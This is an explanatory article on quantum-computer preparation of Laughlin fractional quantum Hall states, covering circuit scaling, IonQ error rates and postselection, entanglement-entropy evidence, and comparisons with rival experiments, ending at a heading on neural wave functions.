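Shen and colleagues account for this in the published paper, where they now expect the number of passes, which they call repetitions, to grow at least linearly with the size of the system. The number of gates per repetition also grows linearly, so the total number of gates must grow at least as the square of the size. They also specify in their post on Amazon's blog that the figures of 369 and 883 gates are for a single repetition, although a caption in the post still describes the circuit as scaling linearly.

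The last column below gives the total, assuming that one repetition is enough for sixteen qubits and that the number of repetitions grows in proportion to the number of qubits. The 100-qubit row is an extrapolation of the trend.

| Electrons | Qubits | Gates in one repetition | Total gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 16 | 369 | 369 |
| 8 | 22 | 543 | about 750 |
| 10 | 28 | 711 | about 1,240 |
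| 12 | 34 | 883 | about 1,880 |
| 34 | 100 | about 2,770 | about 17,300 |

Quadratic growth is still much slower than the exponential growth of exact diagonalization. Thirty-four electrons can occupy 100 orbitals in about 6 × 10²⁶ ways, too many for an ordinary computer to list. The method is scalable in that sense, but it requires considerably more resources than the figures in the preprint's table imply.

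Keeping the cylinder round also increases the number of gates needed. Its circumference must grow as electrons are added, from 10 for six electrons to about 14.6 for 12. The rings then sit closer together, and the repulsion reaches across more orbitals. At a circumference of 10, the discarded V₄₁ is about half as strong as V₃₁, but at 14.6 the two are nearly equal, so a cut-off of 4 would no longer be justified. If the cut-off had to grow in proportion to the circumference, the number of kinds of term would grow roughly in proportion to the number of qubits, and the number of gates in even a single repetition would grow quadratically.

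Another option is to lengthen the cylinder and keep its circumference at 10. The five layers are then still enough, but the problem also stays easier for ordinary computers. The entanglement between two halves of a cylinder depends on its circumference, not its length, and classical methods called tensor networks can handle long systems with limited entanglement. A quantum computer would have the clearest advantage on wide cylinders, but this circuit is least suited to them.

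Tuning the circuit is another difficulty, because Shen and colleagues did it by simulating all the qubits on an ordinary computer. For larger systems, they propose reusing the numbers found for six electrons. In tests with up to ten electrons, the average errors in the density and in the correlations between pairs of orbitals stayed constant as the system grew. The fidelity fell, but some decline is inevitable because small errors in each part of a system compound. If they compounded at the same rate per electron, a fidelity of 0.93 for six electrons would fall to about 0.66 for 34.

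Re-optimizing the parameters for each larger system did not raise the fidelity. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the six-electron parameters carry over and that the method resists barren plateaus, regions where the energy hardly changes with any parameter, so an optimizer has no slope to follow. The result is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that one repetition with five parameters had already reached its maximum fidelity. Barren plateaus mostly affect circuits with many more parameters, so a five-parameter circuit is a weak test of whether the method resists them.

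The constant local errors are encouraging for measuring the electrons' density or spacing, but less informative about topological order, which local measurements can't detect. To settle whether the method scales, someone would have to run or simulate circuits with several repetitions on larger and wider cylinders and check that the fidelity stays high and the entanglement stays accurate. The published tests of larger systems all use a fixed number of repetitions.

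## Running the circuit and checking the state

Gates on a real quantum computer introduce errors, and most runs of the 369-gate circuit contain at least one. Shen and colleagues therefore had to pick out a weak signal from a lot of noise and then test whether it came from a Laughlin state.

### Two trapped-ion machines

The team used two IonQ computers through Amazon Braket. Their qubits are ytterbium ions held in a row by electric fields, and lasers perform the gates. Any two ions can interact directly, so the circuit needs no extra gates to bring distant qubits together.

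| | Aria-1 | Forte-1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qubits | 25 | 36 |
| Mean two-qubit gate fidelity | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| Measurements | Density and correlations | Entanglement entropy |

A gate's fidelity is roughly the chance that it works without an error. If errors are independent, the chance that n gates all work is the fidelity raised to the power n. About 300 gates can affect any one qubit, and with a fidelity of 0.985 the chance that they all work is 0.985³⁰⁰, or 0.011. Shen and colleagues therefore estimated that only about 1 per cent of the signal on Aria-1 would survive. Errors from single-qubit gates and readout matter less. On the day of the experiment, Aria-1's single-qubit gates had a fidelity of 99.97 per cent. Its readout fidelity was 99.44 per cent, which gives a 91 per cent chance of reading all sixteen qubits correctly.

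The same calculation shows how much Forte-1's better gates would help with larger circuits. The last row uses the earlier estimate of the gates needed for 12 electrons, which assumes that the number of repetitions grows with the system.

| Gates | Circuit | Aria-1 | Forte-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | Six electrons, gates affecting one qubit | 1.1% | 41% |
| 369 | Six electrons, all gates | 0.4% | 33% |
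| 883 | 12 electrons, one repetition | 0.00016% | 7% |
| 1,880 | 12 electrons, with more repetitions | Practically zero | 0.4% |

With 883 gates, Aria-1 would complete about one run in 600,000 without an error, and Forte-1 about one in 14.

The Forte-1 figures depend heavily on how well the machine was working that day. Both *Pathfinding Quantum Simulations of Neutrinoless Double-Beta Decay* (2025) and *End-to-end performance of quantum-accelerated large-scale linear algebra workflows* (2026) give a median two-qubit fidelity of 99.3 per cent for IonQ's Forte. At that fidelity, the table's 41 per cent falls to 12 per cent and its 7 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

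### Averaging out errors and discarding bad runs

Some errors repeat in every run. For example, a laser pulse might always rotate a particular ion slightly too far. IonQ's built-in remedy, debiasing, splits a job into 25 versions of the same circuit. According to IonQ, the versions assign the qubits to different ions or build the gates in different ways, so each has different systematic errors. These errors partly cancel when the computer combines the results.

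Debiasing does not remove random errors. *Enhancing quantum computer performance via symmetrization* (Maksymov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reported improvements of up to a hundredfold in tests of the method on an Aria machine. Those gains came from voting, which selects the most common result across the versions and works when a circuit has one or a few correct outputs. For circuits with many possible outputs, voting can distort the result, and plain averaging improved the match by a factor of two at most. The smaller gain is the relevant one for the Laughlin state, which is spread over many patterns of occupied orbitals.

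With debiasing alone, the densities Shen and colleagues measured had roughly the right shape but were shifted towards 0.5, the value for completely random qubits. The team therefore added postselection, discarding results that break a conservation law. Every gate layer in the circuit preserves the number of electrons and the sum of the occupied orbital numbers, which corresponds to the electrons' centre of mass. A result with five or seven electrons, or with the wrong sum, must come from an error.

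Only about 10 per cent of the 5,000 runs passed both checks. With 500 results left, the statistical uncertainty in each orbital's density is about 0.02.

A run can pass the checks and still contain errors. By the estimate above, only 0.4 per cent of runs on Aria-1 had no gate error. Random results would pass less than 1 per cent of the time, because only about 500 of the 65,536 possible strings satisfy both conditions. Error-free runs and random results together account for little more than a tenth of the runs that passed. Most of the others probably contained errors that the checks can't detect, such as a change in a phase. *Symmetry Constrained Quantum Error Mitigation for the Schwinger Model* (2026) also describes errors that go unnoticed because they respect the conservation law.

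Postselection also becomes harder as circuits grow, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the share that pass. *Practical Error Suppression and Mitigation for Reliable Quantum Computing* (2026) gives an example with 100 checks. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of finding an error, 37 per cent of runs pass and an experiment needs 2.7 times as many runs. If the chance is 5 per cent, 0.6 per cent pass and the experiment needs 169 times as many.

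The 10 per cent pass rate on Aria-1 gives a rough forecast for the Laughlin circuit. It implies that the checks catch about four in ten errors. If that proportion stays the same, the requirements for 500 usable results are:

| Machine | Gates | Share of runs kept | Runs needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aria-1 | 369 | 10% (measured) | 5,000 |
| Aria-1 | 883 | 0.4% | About 120,000 |
| Forte-1 | 883 | 33% | About 1,500 |
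| Forte-1 | 1,880 | 10% | About 5,000 |

On Aria-1 with 1,880 gates, the predicted share is 0.0008 per cent. About 0.1 per cent of random 34-qubit strings would pass both checks, so nearly all the results kept would be noise. Forte-1 could still collect enough data, but only about one in five of the runs kept at 883 gates would be error-free.

Other researchers have run larger circuits on IonQ's Forte machines. *Pathfinding Quantum Simulations of Neutrinoless Double-Beta Decay* used 32 qubits and, in the final experiment, 470 two-qubit gates. It combined debiasing with postselection on conserved charges and found a clear signal. An earlier run with 2,356 gates mainly showed the limits of the approach. A Laughlin circuit for 12 electrons would fall between these two in size.

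### Density at the edges and in the middle

On Aria-1, the density was highest near the two ends of the cylinder. Further in, it oscillated around one third, then levelled off in the middle. These results agreed well with exact diagonalization.

Postselection guarantees part of this agreement. Once every result has six electrons in sixteen orbitals, the average density has to be 0.375, so the drift towards 0.5 would disappear even from random data. If the middle has a density of one third, the ends must hold extra electrons, because sixteen orbitals at one third would contain only 5.33 electrons.

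The shape of the density is better evidence, because random strings and the circuit's starting pattern can both pass the two checks, but neither gives a density like the measured one. By a rough estimate, random strings that pass would give a nearly flat density of 0.35 to 0.39, slightly lower at the ends. The starting pattern, 100100…1001, gives a density that jumps between one and zero.

In their preprint, Shen and colleagues call the density oscillations evidence of "chiral edge modes", in which disturbances travel along an edge in only one direction. But a density measurement of a state that does not change with time cannot show movement. To demonstrate chirality, the team would have to disturb one edge and follow the disturbance. In their 2026 post on Amazon's blog, they use the more careful phrase "density structures of the edge modes".

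Shen and colleagues also interpret the plateau in the middle as a sign that the liquid is incompressible, meaning that squeezing in more electrons takes a finite amount of energy. But a compressible liquid can have a uniform density too. A direct test would measure how the state responds to an added electron or a change in the magnetic field.

### The correlation hole

The team used the same data to test how strongly the electrons avoid each other. For orbitals i and j, they calculated

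C = ⟨nᵢnⱼ⟩ − ⟨nᵢ⟩⟨nⱼ⟩,

where n is one for an occupied orbital and zero for an empty one, and the brackets denote an average over the runs. If the two orbitals are independent, C is zero. A negative value means that both are occupied less often than their densities would predict. At a density of one third, the lowest possible value is −1/9, for two orbitals that are never occupied together.

Shen and colleagues averaged C over pairs of orbitals with the same separation, leaving out the two orbitals nearest each end. The average was strongly negative at separations below four orbitals, oscillated at medium separations and was close to zero at separations of seven or more. The dip at short distances is called the correlation hole. On a cylinder with a circumference of 10, neighbouring orbitals are 0.63 magnetic lengths apart, so the hole extends about 2.5 magnetic lengths. The positions of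 the peaks and dips matched exact diagonalization.

This rules out more alternatives than the density does. In the starting pattern, each orbital is always full or always empty, so C is zero everywhere. Random strings that pass the checks would have only weak negative correlations, with no distinct hole. The measured state therefore fluctuates among many patterns in which the electrons stay apart, as they do in a Laughlin liquid.

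### Why these tests cannot show a superposition

The density and the correlation function come from reading which orbitals are occupied. These readings show how often each pattern of occupied orbitals occurs, but not whether the patterns are in a quantum superposition. For example, reading the orbitals of the three-electron Laughlin state on a sphere gives 1001001, 0101010 and 0011100 one seventh of the time each, and 1000110 and 0110001 two sevenths of the time each. An ordinary computer that picked among these five strings at random with the same probabilities would reproduce the density and all the correlations exactly.

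A random mixture of this kind has no entanglement and no anyons. The Laughlin state also depends on the relative signs of the patterns, and reading the orbitals erases those signs. In *Hidden Coherence and Controlled Quasihole Motion in a Fermionic Laughlin State*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the full state of a seven-qubit system, so they could check directly for a superposition.

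Fully reconstructing the state of sixteen qubits would take far too many measurements. Measuring the energy would be easier and would test some of the signs, because the terms that move electrons connect different patterns. But Expósito, Aseginolaza and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Quantum Utility in Correlated Topological Matter*, caution that a state can have low energy but the wrong symmetry.

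### Measuring the entanglement entropy

In the published study, Shen and colleagues added a test that depends on more than the occupied orbitals. They measured the entropy of a region of six neighbouring qubits in the middle of the chain, using

S₂ = −ln Tr(ρ²),

where ρ describes the state of the region alone. Tr(ρ²), called the purity, is 1 if the region is in a definite quantum state, which makes the entropy zero. If the region is completely random, the purity is 1/64 and the entropy is 6 ln 2, or 4.16. When the whole register is in a definite state, any entropy in the region comes from entanglement with the other qubits.

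In a liquid with topological order, the entropy follows a straight line as the circumference L changes:

S₂ = αL − γ.

The first term comes from ordinary entanglement across the region's two boundaries, and α depends on the details of the system. The constant γ is the topological entanglement entropy. For a state with Abelian anyons, each boundary contributes ln √m to γ, where m is the number of types of excitation, counting "no excitation" as one. The one-third Laughlin state has three types, with charges of 0, e/3 and 2e/3. Two boundaries therefore give γ = 2 ln √3 = 1.10, and the line should meet the vertical axis at −1.10.

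To measure the purity, the team rotated each of the six qubits in a random direction before reading it. If a single qubit is in a definite state, some rotations make one reading much more likely than the other. If it is completely random, both readings remain equally likely whatever the rotation. The purity therefore depends on how much the probabilities vary between rotations. For n qubits, the formula is

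Tr(ρ²) = 2ⁿ Σ (−2)^(−D(s,s′)) P(s)P(s′),

averaged over the rotations. The sum runs over all pairs of outcomes s and s′, P is the probability of each, and D is the number of qubits on which they differ.

Shen and colleagues ran the circuit 300 times for each of 200 sets of random rotations, or 60,000 times. They repeated the measurement at different circumferences, fitted a straight line and found an intercept of −0.92 ± 0.17. A noiseless simulation of the circuit gave −1.09.

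The measured intercept is about one standard error from the theoretical value and more than five from zero, but it identifies the type of topological order less precisely. A γ of 0.92 corresponds to 2.5 types of excitation, with an uncertainty range of 2.1 to 3.0. An Abelian state with two types would have an intercept of −0.69, which is only 1.4 standard errors from the measurement.

### Noise in the entropy measurement

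Errors make a region more random, so they raise its entropy even if they create no entanglement. Shen and colleagues attribute a slight upward drift in their data to this effect. A mixture of patterns with no entanglement would also have entropy. The team could have distinguished such a mixture from an entangled state by measuring the purity of all sixteen qubits, but that would take far more runs.

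Noise that adds the same entropy at every circumference shifts the line upwards and brings the negative intercept closer to zero. Points already near the maximum of 4.16 cannot rise as much, so the line also becomes flatter, which again moves the intercept towards zero. The measured intercept is closer to zero than the noiseless one. Noise could make the intercept too negative only if it added more entropy at larger circumferences, which is possible in principle because the gate angles change with the circumference and some angles may cause more errors than others.

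The postselection used on Aria-1 was not possible with this method. *Quantum Error Mitigation* (2022) explains that direct postselection requires measuring the conserved quantity and the quantity of interest in the same run. After random rotations, the number of qubits that read 1 no longer equals the number of electrons in the region. Counting electrons in the other ten qubits doesn't help, because electrons move between the region and its surroundings, so only the total stays constant.

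To get around this, Forte-1's twenty spare qubits could have recorded a conserved quantity before the rotations, but this would have added gates and errors. Researchers can also apply the check mathematically afterwards. However, according to *Quantum Error Mitigated Classical Shadows* (2023), the number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the number of qubits in the conserved quantity, which here involves all sixteen.

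Debiasing was probably unavailable as well. AWS's *Error mitigation techniques on IonQ devices* gives its minimum as 2,500 runs per job, or 500 for customers who reserve the machine, but each set of rotations had only 300. The entropy measurement therefore relied mainly on the better gates of Forte-1.

The intercept drifted by only 0.17, which is encouraging. If 41 per cent of the signal survived and the rest were completely random, the entropy would rise by as much as 1.8. Unless the team also corrected the data for noise, which the Amazon post does not mention, most errors must have damaged the region much less than this simple estimate assumes. The small drift is also the best evidence for a real superposition, because a random mixture of the patterns should have had an entropy well above the noiseless value.

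### How much the intercept proves

The intercept is an extrapolation to a cylinder of zero circumference, so it depends on which circumferences go into the fit. The simplified state that Rahmani and colleagues built from squeezing moves alone, which lacks the Laughlin liquid's topological order, shows how misleading this can be. For the middle six of sixteen orbitals, its entropy is:

| Circumference | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
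| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entropy S₂ | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

A straight line through the first three points has an intercept of −1.08, almost exactly the value for a Laughlin state, but a fit to all five gives −0.25 and a fit to the last three gives +0.77. A negative intercept is therefore convincing only if the entropy keeps rising linearly on cylinders with a circumference of around 10.

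The region is also small. The theoretical value assumes that its two boundaries are too far apart to influence each other. But the region's six orbitals span only 3.8 magnetic lengths at a circumference of 10, and the correlations measured on Aria-1 did not die out until a separation of seven orbitals.

These problems are manageable for six electrons because the exact answer is known. The noiseless circuit closely matches the Laughlin state, its entropy gives an intercept close to the theoretical value, and the measured entropy was only slightly higher. Shen and colleagues call the result "compelling evidence" of topological order. It is good evidence that the machine came close to the intended state, but an intercept from such a small region would be weak evidence of topological order if the intended state were unknown.

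None of the three tests examines the anyons themselves. Shen and colleagues list this as future work, which would involve moving the anyons around one another. Expósito and colleagues propose another test: looking for the liquid's three lowest-energy states on a doughnut-shaped surface. They argue that cylinder experiments emphasize a nearly one-dimensional version of the problem.

### Why this is not a quantum advantage

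A quantum computer has an advantage when it solves a problem that ordinary computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. The six-electron Laughlin state is far too small to show this advantage, since a laptop can calculate it exactly.

The experiment also depended on an ordinary computer having already solved the problem. Before Aria-1 made its 5,000 runs, Shen and colleagues had simulated the circuit many times to tune it, and they knew the exact Laughlin state. *Preparation of a Laughlin-like fractional Chern insulator on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026), which reports a related experiment, notes that this kind of approach is feasible only if the classical preparation and optimization remain computationally manageable as the system grows.

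The quantum computer was also slower than an ordinary computer, which can calculate the same entropy in seconds and without statistical uncertainty. A two-qubit gate on Forte takes about 0.95 milliseconds. If the gates run one after another, a single run takes about a third of a second, and the 60,000 runs for one entropy value take about six hours.

Somewhat larger versions would not change this. Shen and colleagues themselves simulated up to ten electrons. Twelve electrons need 34 qubits, but the conservation laws leave only about eight million patterns. Even without such shortcuts, *Pathfinding Quantum Simulations of Neutrinoless Double-Beta Decay* simulated 32-qubit circuits exactly on four graphics processors.

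The experiment showed that a commercial machine could run a circuit of several hundred gates and, with heavy filtering, reproduce detailed properties of a strongly correlated state. Shen and colleagues plan to use this state as a starting point for other calculations, which will add more gates. Researchers can apply the same filter at the end only if the added steps preserve the same quantities. Moving an anyon by pushing on it at one point, for example, would preserve the number of electrons but generally not their centre of mass. Checking only the number of electrons is a much weaker filter, since 12 per cent of random sixteen-qubit strings contain six electrons.

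Shen and colleagues also propose using their three tests as a benchmark for systems that ordinary computers cannot solve. Density and correlations would be easy to measure in such systems, but entropy would be harder because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of qubits in the region. On a cylinder with a circumference of 14.6, which suits 12 electrons, the region would need nine qubits instead of six to keep its boundaries the same distance apart.

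## Other laboratory and quantum-computer versions of the Laughlin state

Physicists had produced Laughlin states outside semiconductors before the Washington experiment. In their March 2025 preprint, Shen and colleagues acknowledged earlier versions made of bosons and said that nobody had yet demonstrated a "genuine fermionic Laughlin state" on a quantum processor. In their post on Amazon's blog, they specified a digital processor, meaning one that runs a sequence of gates. The claim is correct, but only with all of these qualifications. They also wrongly call the Laughlin state "fundamentally new" in the post, though physicists have known about it since the 1980s.

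### Light, cold atoms and two fermions

Most earlier experiments used bosons, for which the exponent in Laughlin's formula must be even instead of odd. The simplest case is (zᵢ − zⱼ)², which half fills the lowest level.

In 2020, a group at the University of Chicago made a Laughlin state from pairs of photons in an optical cavity. A Harvard group followed in 2023 with two atoms on a grid of 16 sites, as Physics World reported. In 2024, Wang, Liu and colleagues used photons in a superconducting circuit (*Realization of fractional quantum Hall state with interacting photons*). These were analog experiments, in which the researchers built a system whose particles behave as if they were in a magnetic field, then guided the particles into the desired state.

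The closest precedent for a fermionic state is also analog. In *Realization of a Laughlin State of Two Rapidly Rotating Fermions*, Lunt, Hill and colleagues (2024) held two fermionic atoms in an optical tweezer, a tightly focused laser beam, and rotated them rapidly. Rotation affects neutral atoms much as a magnetic field affects charged particles. The team then imaged the individual atoms and their spins, sampling positions from the Laughlin wave function.

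The two-atom state is more genuine than the Washington one in that its atoms were real fermions, whereas IonQ's fixed ions only record which orbitals simulated electrons occupy. But a single pair has no interior and cannot show how several particles avoid one another at once. Cold atoms usually interact only on contact, and two fermions with the same spin never make contact, so the two atoms presumably had opposite spins. The wave function of such a pair can have the even exponent of a bosonic Laughlin state.

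### Electrons on thin cylinders

The word "genuine" matters most for earlier work on quantum computers. Rahmani and colleagues published their circuit for thin cylinders in 2020, and others soon ran similar circuits on quantum computers. In 2022, researchers suddenly changed the geometry of a thin-cylinder state and observed the resulting oscillations, which physicists call gravitons by analogy with gravity. In a 2023 experiment, researchers moved quasiholes, excitations with missing charge, around one another.

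Three of the researchers behind this work later measured another property of the liquid, its Hall viscosity, in *Hall viscosity of the Laughlin state on noisy quantum computers* (Kirmani, Allocca and colleagues, 2025). Hall viscosity is a sideways response to a slow change in the liquid's shape, and it uses up no energy. It has a quantized value in a true fractional quantum Hall liquid, but nobody has managed to measure it in a semiconductor.

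The team simulated four electrons in twelve orbitals. On a thin cylinder, each pair of neighbouring electrons is either in its regular position or squeezed together, so three qubits could describe the three pairs. The team used a fourth qubit to measure the overlap between versions of the state with slightly different shapes. For each cylinder circumference, they ran four circuits on an IBM computer, 320,000 times each.

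The results closely followed the exact values for the thin-cylinder model, so the experiment shows that the measurement works on a quantum computer. Kirmani and colleagues acknowledge that these values are not quantized, because the model leaves out most of the interaction.

Wu and colleagues, who developed a rival method, agree that thin-cylinder states do not accurately represent the long-range entanglement of a Laughlin liquid. If "genuine" means a cylinder about as wide as it is long, Shen and colleagues seem to have been the first to prepare the electron version with gates. The experiments below all came after their preprint.

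The thin-cylinder state still resembles the Laughlin state at a circumference of 10, so the distinction between them is partly a matter of degree. Their entanglement grows differently with the circumference, which is a stronger reason to separate them.

### Writing out a small state exactly

Wu and colleagues put three electrons on a sphere, which has no edges, rather than on a thin cylinder. They build the state directly from its list of five strings and their amplitudes, without using the energy formula. Their circuit sets the first four qubits to the right combination of five patterns, then computes the other three from those four with simple logic. This circuit is exact and uses 14 two-qubit gates. A general-purpose circuit that they tuned to produce the same state needed 32 two-qubit gates to reach a fidelity of 0.979.

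The method depends on a short list of strings. The Laughlin state has 5 strings for three electrons, 16 for four, 59 for five and 247 for six, so a circuit that handles them one by one soon becomes impractical. Even for four electrons, some gates need three control qubits, and each of these gates must be broken down into many two-qubit gates. The 14-gate circuit therefore doesn't show that 355 of the gates Shen and colleagues used were unnecessary.

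In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran the three-electron circuit on seven superconducting qubits and used tomography to reconstruct the full quantum state. Its fidelity to the exact Laughlin state was 0.662. About 75 per cent of the state had the right number of electrons and the right sum of orbital numbers, and within that part the fidelity was 0.886.

The density and correlation measurements on IonQ's Aria-1 left open whether the patterns were in a superposition or a random mixture. A random mixture could have a fidelity of at most 2/7, or 0.29, the share of the most common pattern. A fidelity of 0.662 is therefore possible only if the patterns are in a superposition with roughly the right signs.

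Zhao and colleagues also examined a form of order specific to Laughlin liquids. In Nicholas Read's theory, an electron combined with three vortices behaves like a boson, and the liquid is a condensate of these bosons. A vortex is a point around which the phase of the wave function winds. The team calculated how coherent the composite particles are between two points on the sphere. The coherence extended further than that of bare electrons, and it weakened when the team removed the superposition from the reconstructed state and kept only the probabilities.

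Their evidence for fractional charge is weaker. They added a flux quantum to create a quasihole and found the expected dip in density around it. But the total missing charge on the sphere is one third by construction, because the calculation compares three electrons with a background of ten thirds. In a larger system, the missing charge would level off near one third at some distance from the quasihole, but a three-electron system is too small to show this.

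The team also moved the quasihole around a circle in twelve steps and obtained a phase of 0.381π ± 0.014π. A noiseless simulation of the circuit gave the same value. The team's result is the phase of the strongest component of a noisy state, and it comes from moving one quasihole rather than exchanging two.

Standard tomography takes 3ⁿ measurement settings for n qubits, which is 2,187 for seven qubits and about 43 million for the sixteen that Shen and colleagues used.

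### A lattice version on a superconducting chip

*Preparation of a Laughlin-like fractional Chern insulator on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) is again about bosons. The researchers used a 4 × 4 patch of an IBM chip, with each qubit representing a site that holds one boson or none. They treated opposite edges of the patch as joined, as on the surface of a doughnut. Four bosons on this lattice have an exact Laughlin-like state at half filling.

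The circuit runs its 264 two-qubit gates in 44 consecutive layers, with many gates running at the same time. The number of layers, called the depth, matters because qubits lose their state over time. The team chose the circuit's settings by maximizing the fidelity to a state they had already calculated, whereas Shen and colleagues minimized the energy, which does not require knowing the answer in advance.

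The team discarded runs with the wrong number of bosons, which left a third of the runs, and estimated that 46 per cent of those had no error. By the rough estimates in the previous section, only about 4 per cent of the runs Shen and colleagues kept on Aria-1 had no error.

The researchers also prepared three bosons with two quasiholes and measured the current around them. A current depends on the phases between patterns, so a random mixture would not produce one. The measured current flowed in the predicted direction, and its strength was 0.19 ± 0.06, compared with 0.30 in a noiseless simulation. This is more direct evidence of chirality than the density oscillations at the edges of the Washington state.

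### Why some non-Abelian states need only three layers

*A fractional quantum Hall factory on quantum processors* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) reports the largest numbers, with 18 families of fractional quantum Hall states on IBM chips of up to 156 qubits. One of these, a Read–Rezayi state with non-Abelian anyons, took three layers of two-qubit gates whether it had 8 qubits or 118, but the circuit for the Laughlin state got deeper as the number of electrons grew.

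The reason is visible in the patterns that the electrons form on a thin cylinder:

| State | Pattern | Where squeezing occurs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laughlin | 100 100 100 … | Between every two neighbouring electrons |
| Read–Rezayi | 11100 11100 … | Between the last electron of one cluster and the first of the next |

In both cases, the basic move squeezes a pair of electrons together, turning 1001 into 0110. In the Laughlin pattern, each electron in the middle of the chain belongs to two pairs. Squeezing the first pair in 1001001 gives 0110001, which leaves the shared electron too far from the third electron for those two to be squeezed as well. The circuit must therefore handle the pairs in order, rotating each qubit only if the previous pair has not been squeezed.

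The angles have to allow for this. If t is the relative amplitude of a squeezed pair, the last angle satisfies tan φ = −t, and each earlier one satisfies

tan φⱼ = −t cos φⱼ₊₁.

The cosine is needed because the next pair can squeeze if pair j does not, which reduces the amplitude for neither pair squeezing. With N electrons there are N − 1 pairs and N − 1 consecutive steps.

In the Read–Rezayi pattern, each cluster has three electrons. The first can join a squeeze on the left and the last a squeeze on the right, so no electron belongs to two pairs and all the squeezes can happen at once. Each squeeze takes three two-qubit gates. The 118-qubit state has 24 clusters with 23 gaps between them, so the total is about 69 gates.

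Xu and colleagues say that the more exotic states are easier to prepare, but their results show that the difficulty depends on clustering. One non-Abelian state in their catalogue, the Pfaffian at one-quarter filling, needs a chain like the Laughlin state's, while several Abelian states with two kinds of particle do not. They leave open whether measurements in the middle of a circuit could shorten the chain.

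A constant circuit depth is consistent with the theorem by Bravyi, Hastings and Verstraete on how long topological order takes to create, because lengthening a thin cylinder does not make it two-dimensional. Xu and colleagues cite later theorems that rule out any constant-depth circuit for preparing a wide liquid of this kind, even if the circuit includes measurements partway through.

The thin states are also close to simple patterns. For the Moore–Read state, a related state with clusters of two electrons, Xu and colleagues give the squeezing amplitude as −2 exp(−8π²/L²), where L is the circumference. Each gap therefore has less than a 1 per cent chance of being squeezed at L = 5 and a 14 per cent chance at L = 7.

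For the largest states, the main check was whether the density peaked at the right orbitals, and it did for all 72 electrons on 118 qubits. A row of qubits set to 11100 11100 … without any two-qubit gates would also pass this check. The evidence for fractional charge has a similar weakness. In the Laughlin case, all 4,839 runs that the team kept from one machine gave a charge of exactly −1/3, but the circuit starts from a pattern with an extra gap that already has this charge. Xu and colleagues list testing these large states for superposition as a next step.

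### What this means for the Washington circuit

The circuit of Shen and colleagues has no such chain. It gets deeper because larger systems need more passes, so the August result does not shorten the preparation of the round Laughlin state. Shen and colleagues propose extending their method to the Moore–Read and Read–Rezayi states, but the August result does not make those states easy to prepare on a round cylinder either.

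Xu and colleagues tested the Washington approach by running a five-parameter circuit of the same kind, for six electrons at a circumference of 10, on an IBM chip. Unlike the ions in IonQ's machine, each qubit on the IBM chip connects to at most three others, so moving information between them takes extra gates. The first version had 1,150 two-qubit gates. The team reduced this to 697, with a noiseless fidelity of 0.919. Only 0.8 per cent of runs passed the checks.

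They measured string order to compare this circuit with the thin-cylinder one. Squeezing moves one electron to the right and the next to the left, and string order tests whether these displacements alternate along the chain.

| Circuit at a circumference of 10 | Two-qubit gates | Noiseless fidelity | Measured string order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thin-cylinder chain | 42 | About 0.80 | 0.49 |
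| Washington type | 697 | 0.919 | 0.119 |
| Exact Laughlin state | – | 1 | 0.374 |

The short circuit reproduced its target state almost perfectly, but that state differs slightly from the correct one. The long circuit had a better target state but lost about 70 per cent of the signal to noise. The short circuit therefore came closer to the exact value on this chip. The long circuit could come closer on a machine like IonQ's Forte-1, where it needs about half as many gates.

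### Real advances and easier problems

| Experiment | State | Shape | Qubits | Two-qubit gates | Strongest check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shen and colleagues | Laughlin, 6 electrons | Round cylinder | 16, trapped ions | 369 | Entropy of six qubits |
| Kirmani and colleagues | Laughlin-type, 4 electrons | Thin cylinder | 4, IBM | – | Hall viscosity of the thin model |
| *Preparation of a Laughlin-like fractional Chern insulator on a superconducting quantum processor* | Laughlin-like, 4 bosons | Lattice on a doughnut | 16, IBM | 264 | Current, with 3 bosons |
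| Xu and colleagues | Laughlin-type, 12 electrons | Thin cylinder | 34, IBM | 115 | Density peaks |
| Xu and colleagues | Read–Rezayi, 72 electrons | Thin cylinder | 118, IBM | About 69 | Density peaks |
| Zhao and colleagues | Laughlin, 3 electrons | Sphere | 7, superconducting | 14 | Full tomography |

The number of qubits is a poor guide to how hard these states are to prepare. The 118-qubit state has the simplest structure in the table, and it is that large mostly because of the thin cylinder. It does show that a chip can run a shallow circuit across more than a hundred qubits and still return usable data. Readout errors ruined far more of the runs than gate errors did. The 12-electron Laughlin-type state is twice the size of the Washington one, but it also relies on the thin cylinder, and only about 160 runs passed the checks.

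Zhao and colleagues advanced verification by measuring the superposition itself, which they could do because their system was small. The lattice experiment benefited from bosons, which match the qubits without extra signs, and from a target the team already knew. Its high share of error-free runs is still an improvement, because its circuit is not much shorter than the Washington one. Among the electron experiments, Shen and colleagues combined a round geometry with the largest number of particles, which took more gates and added noise.

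A further result by Xu and colleagues is the most serious competitor to their method. The thin-cylinder circuit passes along the chain only whether the previous pair was squeezed. It can describe thicker cylinders if it passes on more information. The number of alternatives it can track, called the bond dimension, is two for the thin-cylinder circuit. In a classical simulation at a circumference of 10, raising the bond dimension to eight brought the state within 0.01 per cent of the exact one, and the number of gates still grew only linearly with the number of electrons.

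On hardware, raising the bond dimension from two to four roughly halved the error in the density. The circuit for bond dimension eight had 1,568 gates, and noise overwhelmed it. The required bond dimension grows exponentially with the cylinder's circumference, so both this circuit and classical tensor-network calculations become impractical on wide cylinders.

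## AI and quantum computers as rivals and as partners

Like tensor networks, neural networks run on ordinary computers and compete with quantum computers. Physicists use them to represent the wave functions of interacting electrons, and in 2025 two groups applied this method to fractional states in twisted MoTe2. Their results complicate the division of labour between AI and quantum computers in the University of Washington announcement. The announcement describes AI as an inexpensive substitute for a supercomputer, since AI can learn from a small dataset and extrapolate to large systems. It reserves quantum computers for phenomena such as entanglement, which "can be difficult to simulate using traditional computers or AI systems".

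This describes Fan and colleagues' force field well, since it learned from DFT results and predicts only forces. But a neural wave function needs no dataset and represents entangled electrons directly.

### How a neural wave function works

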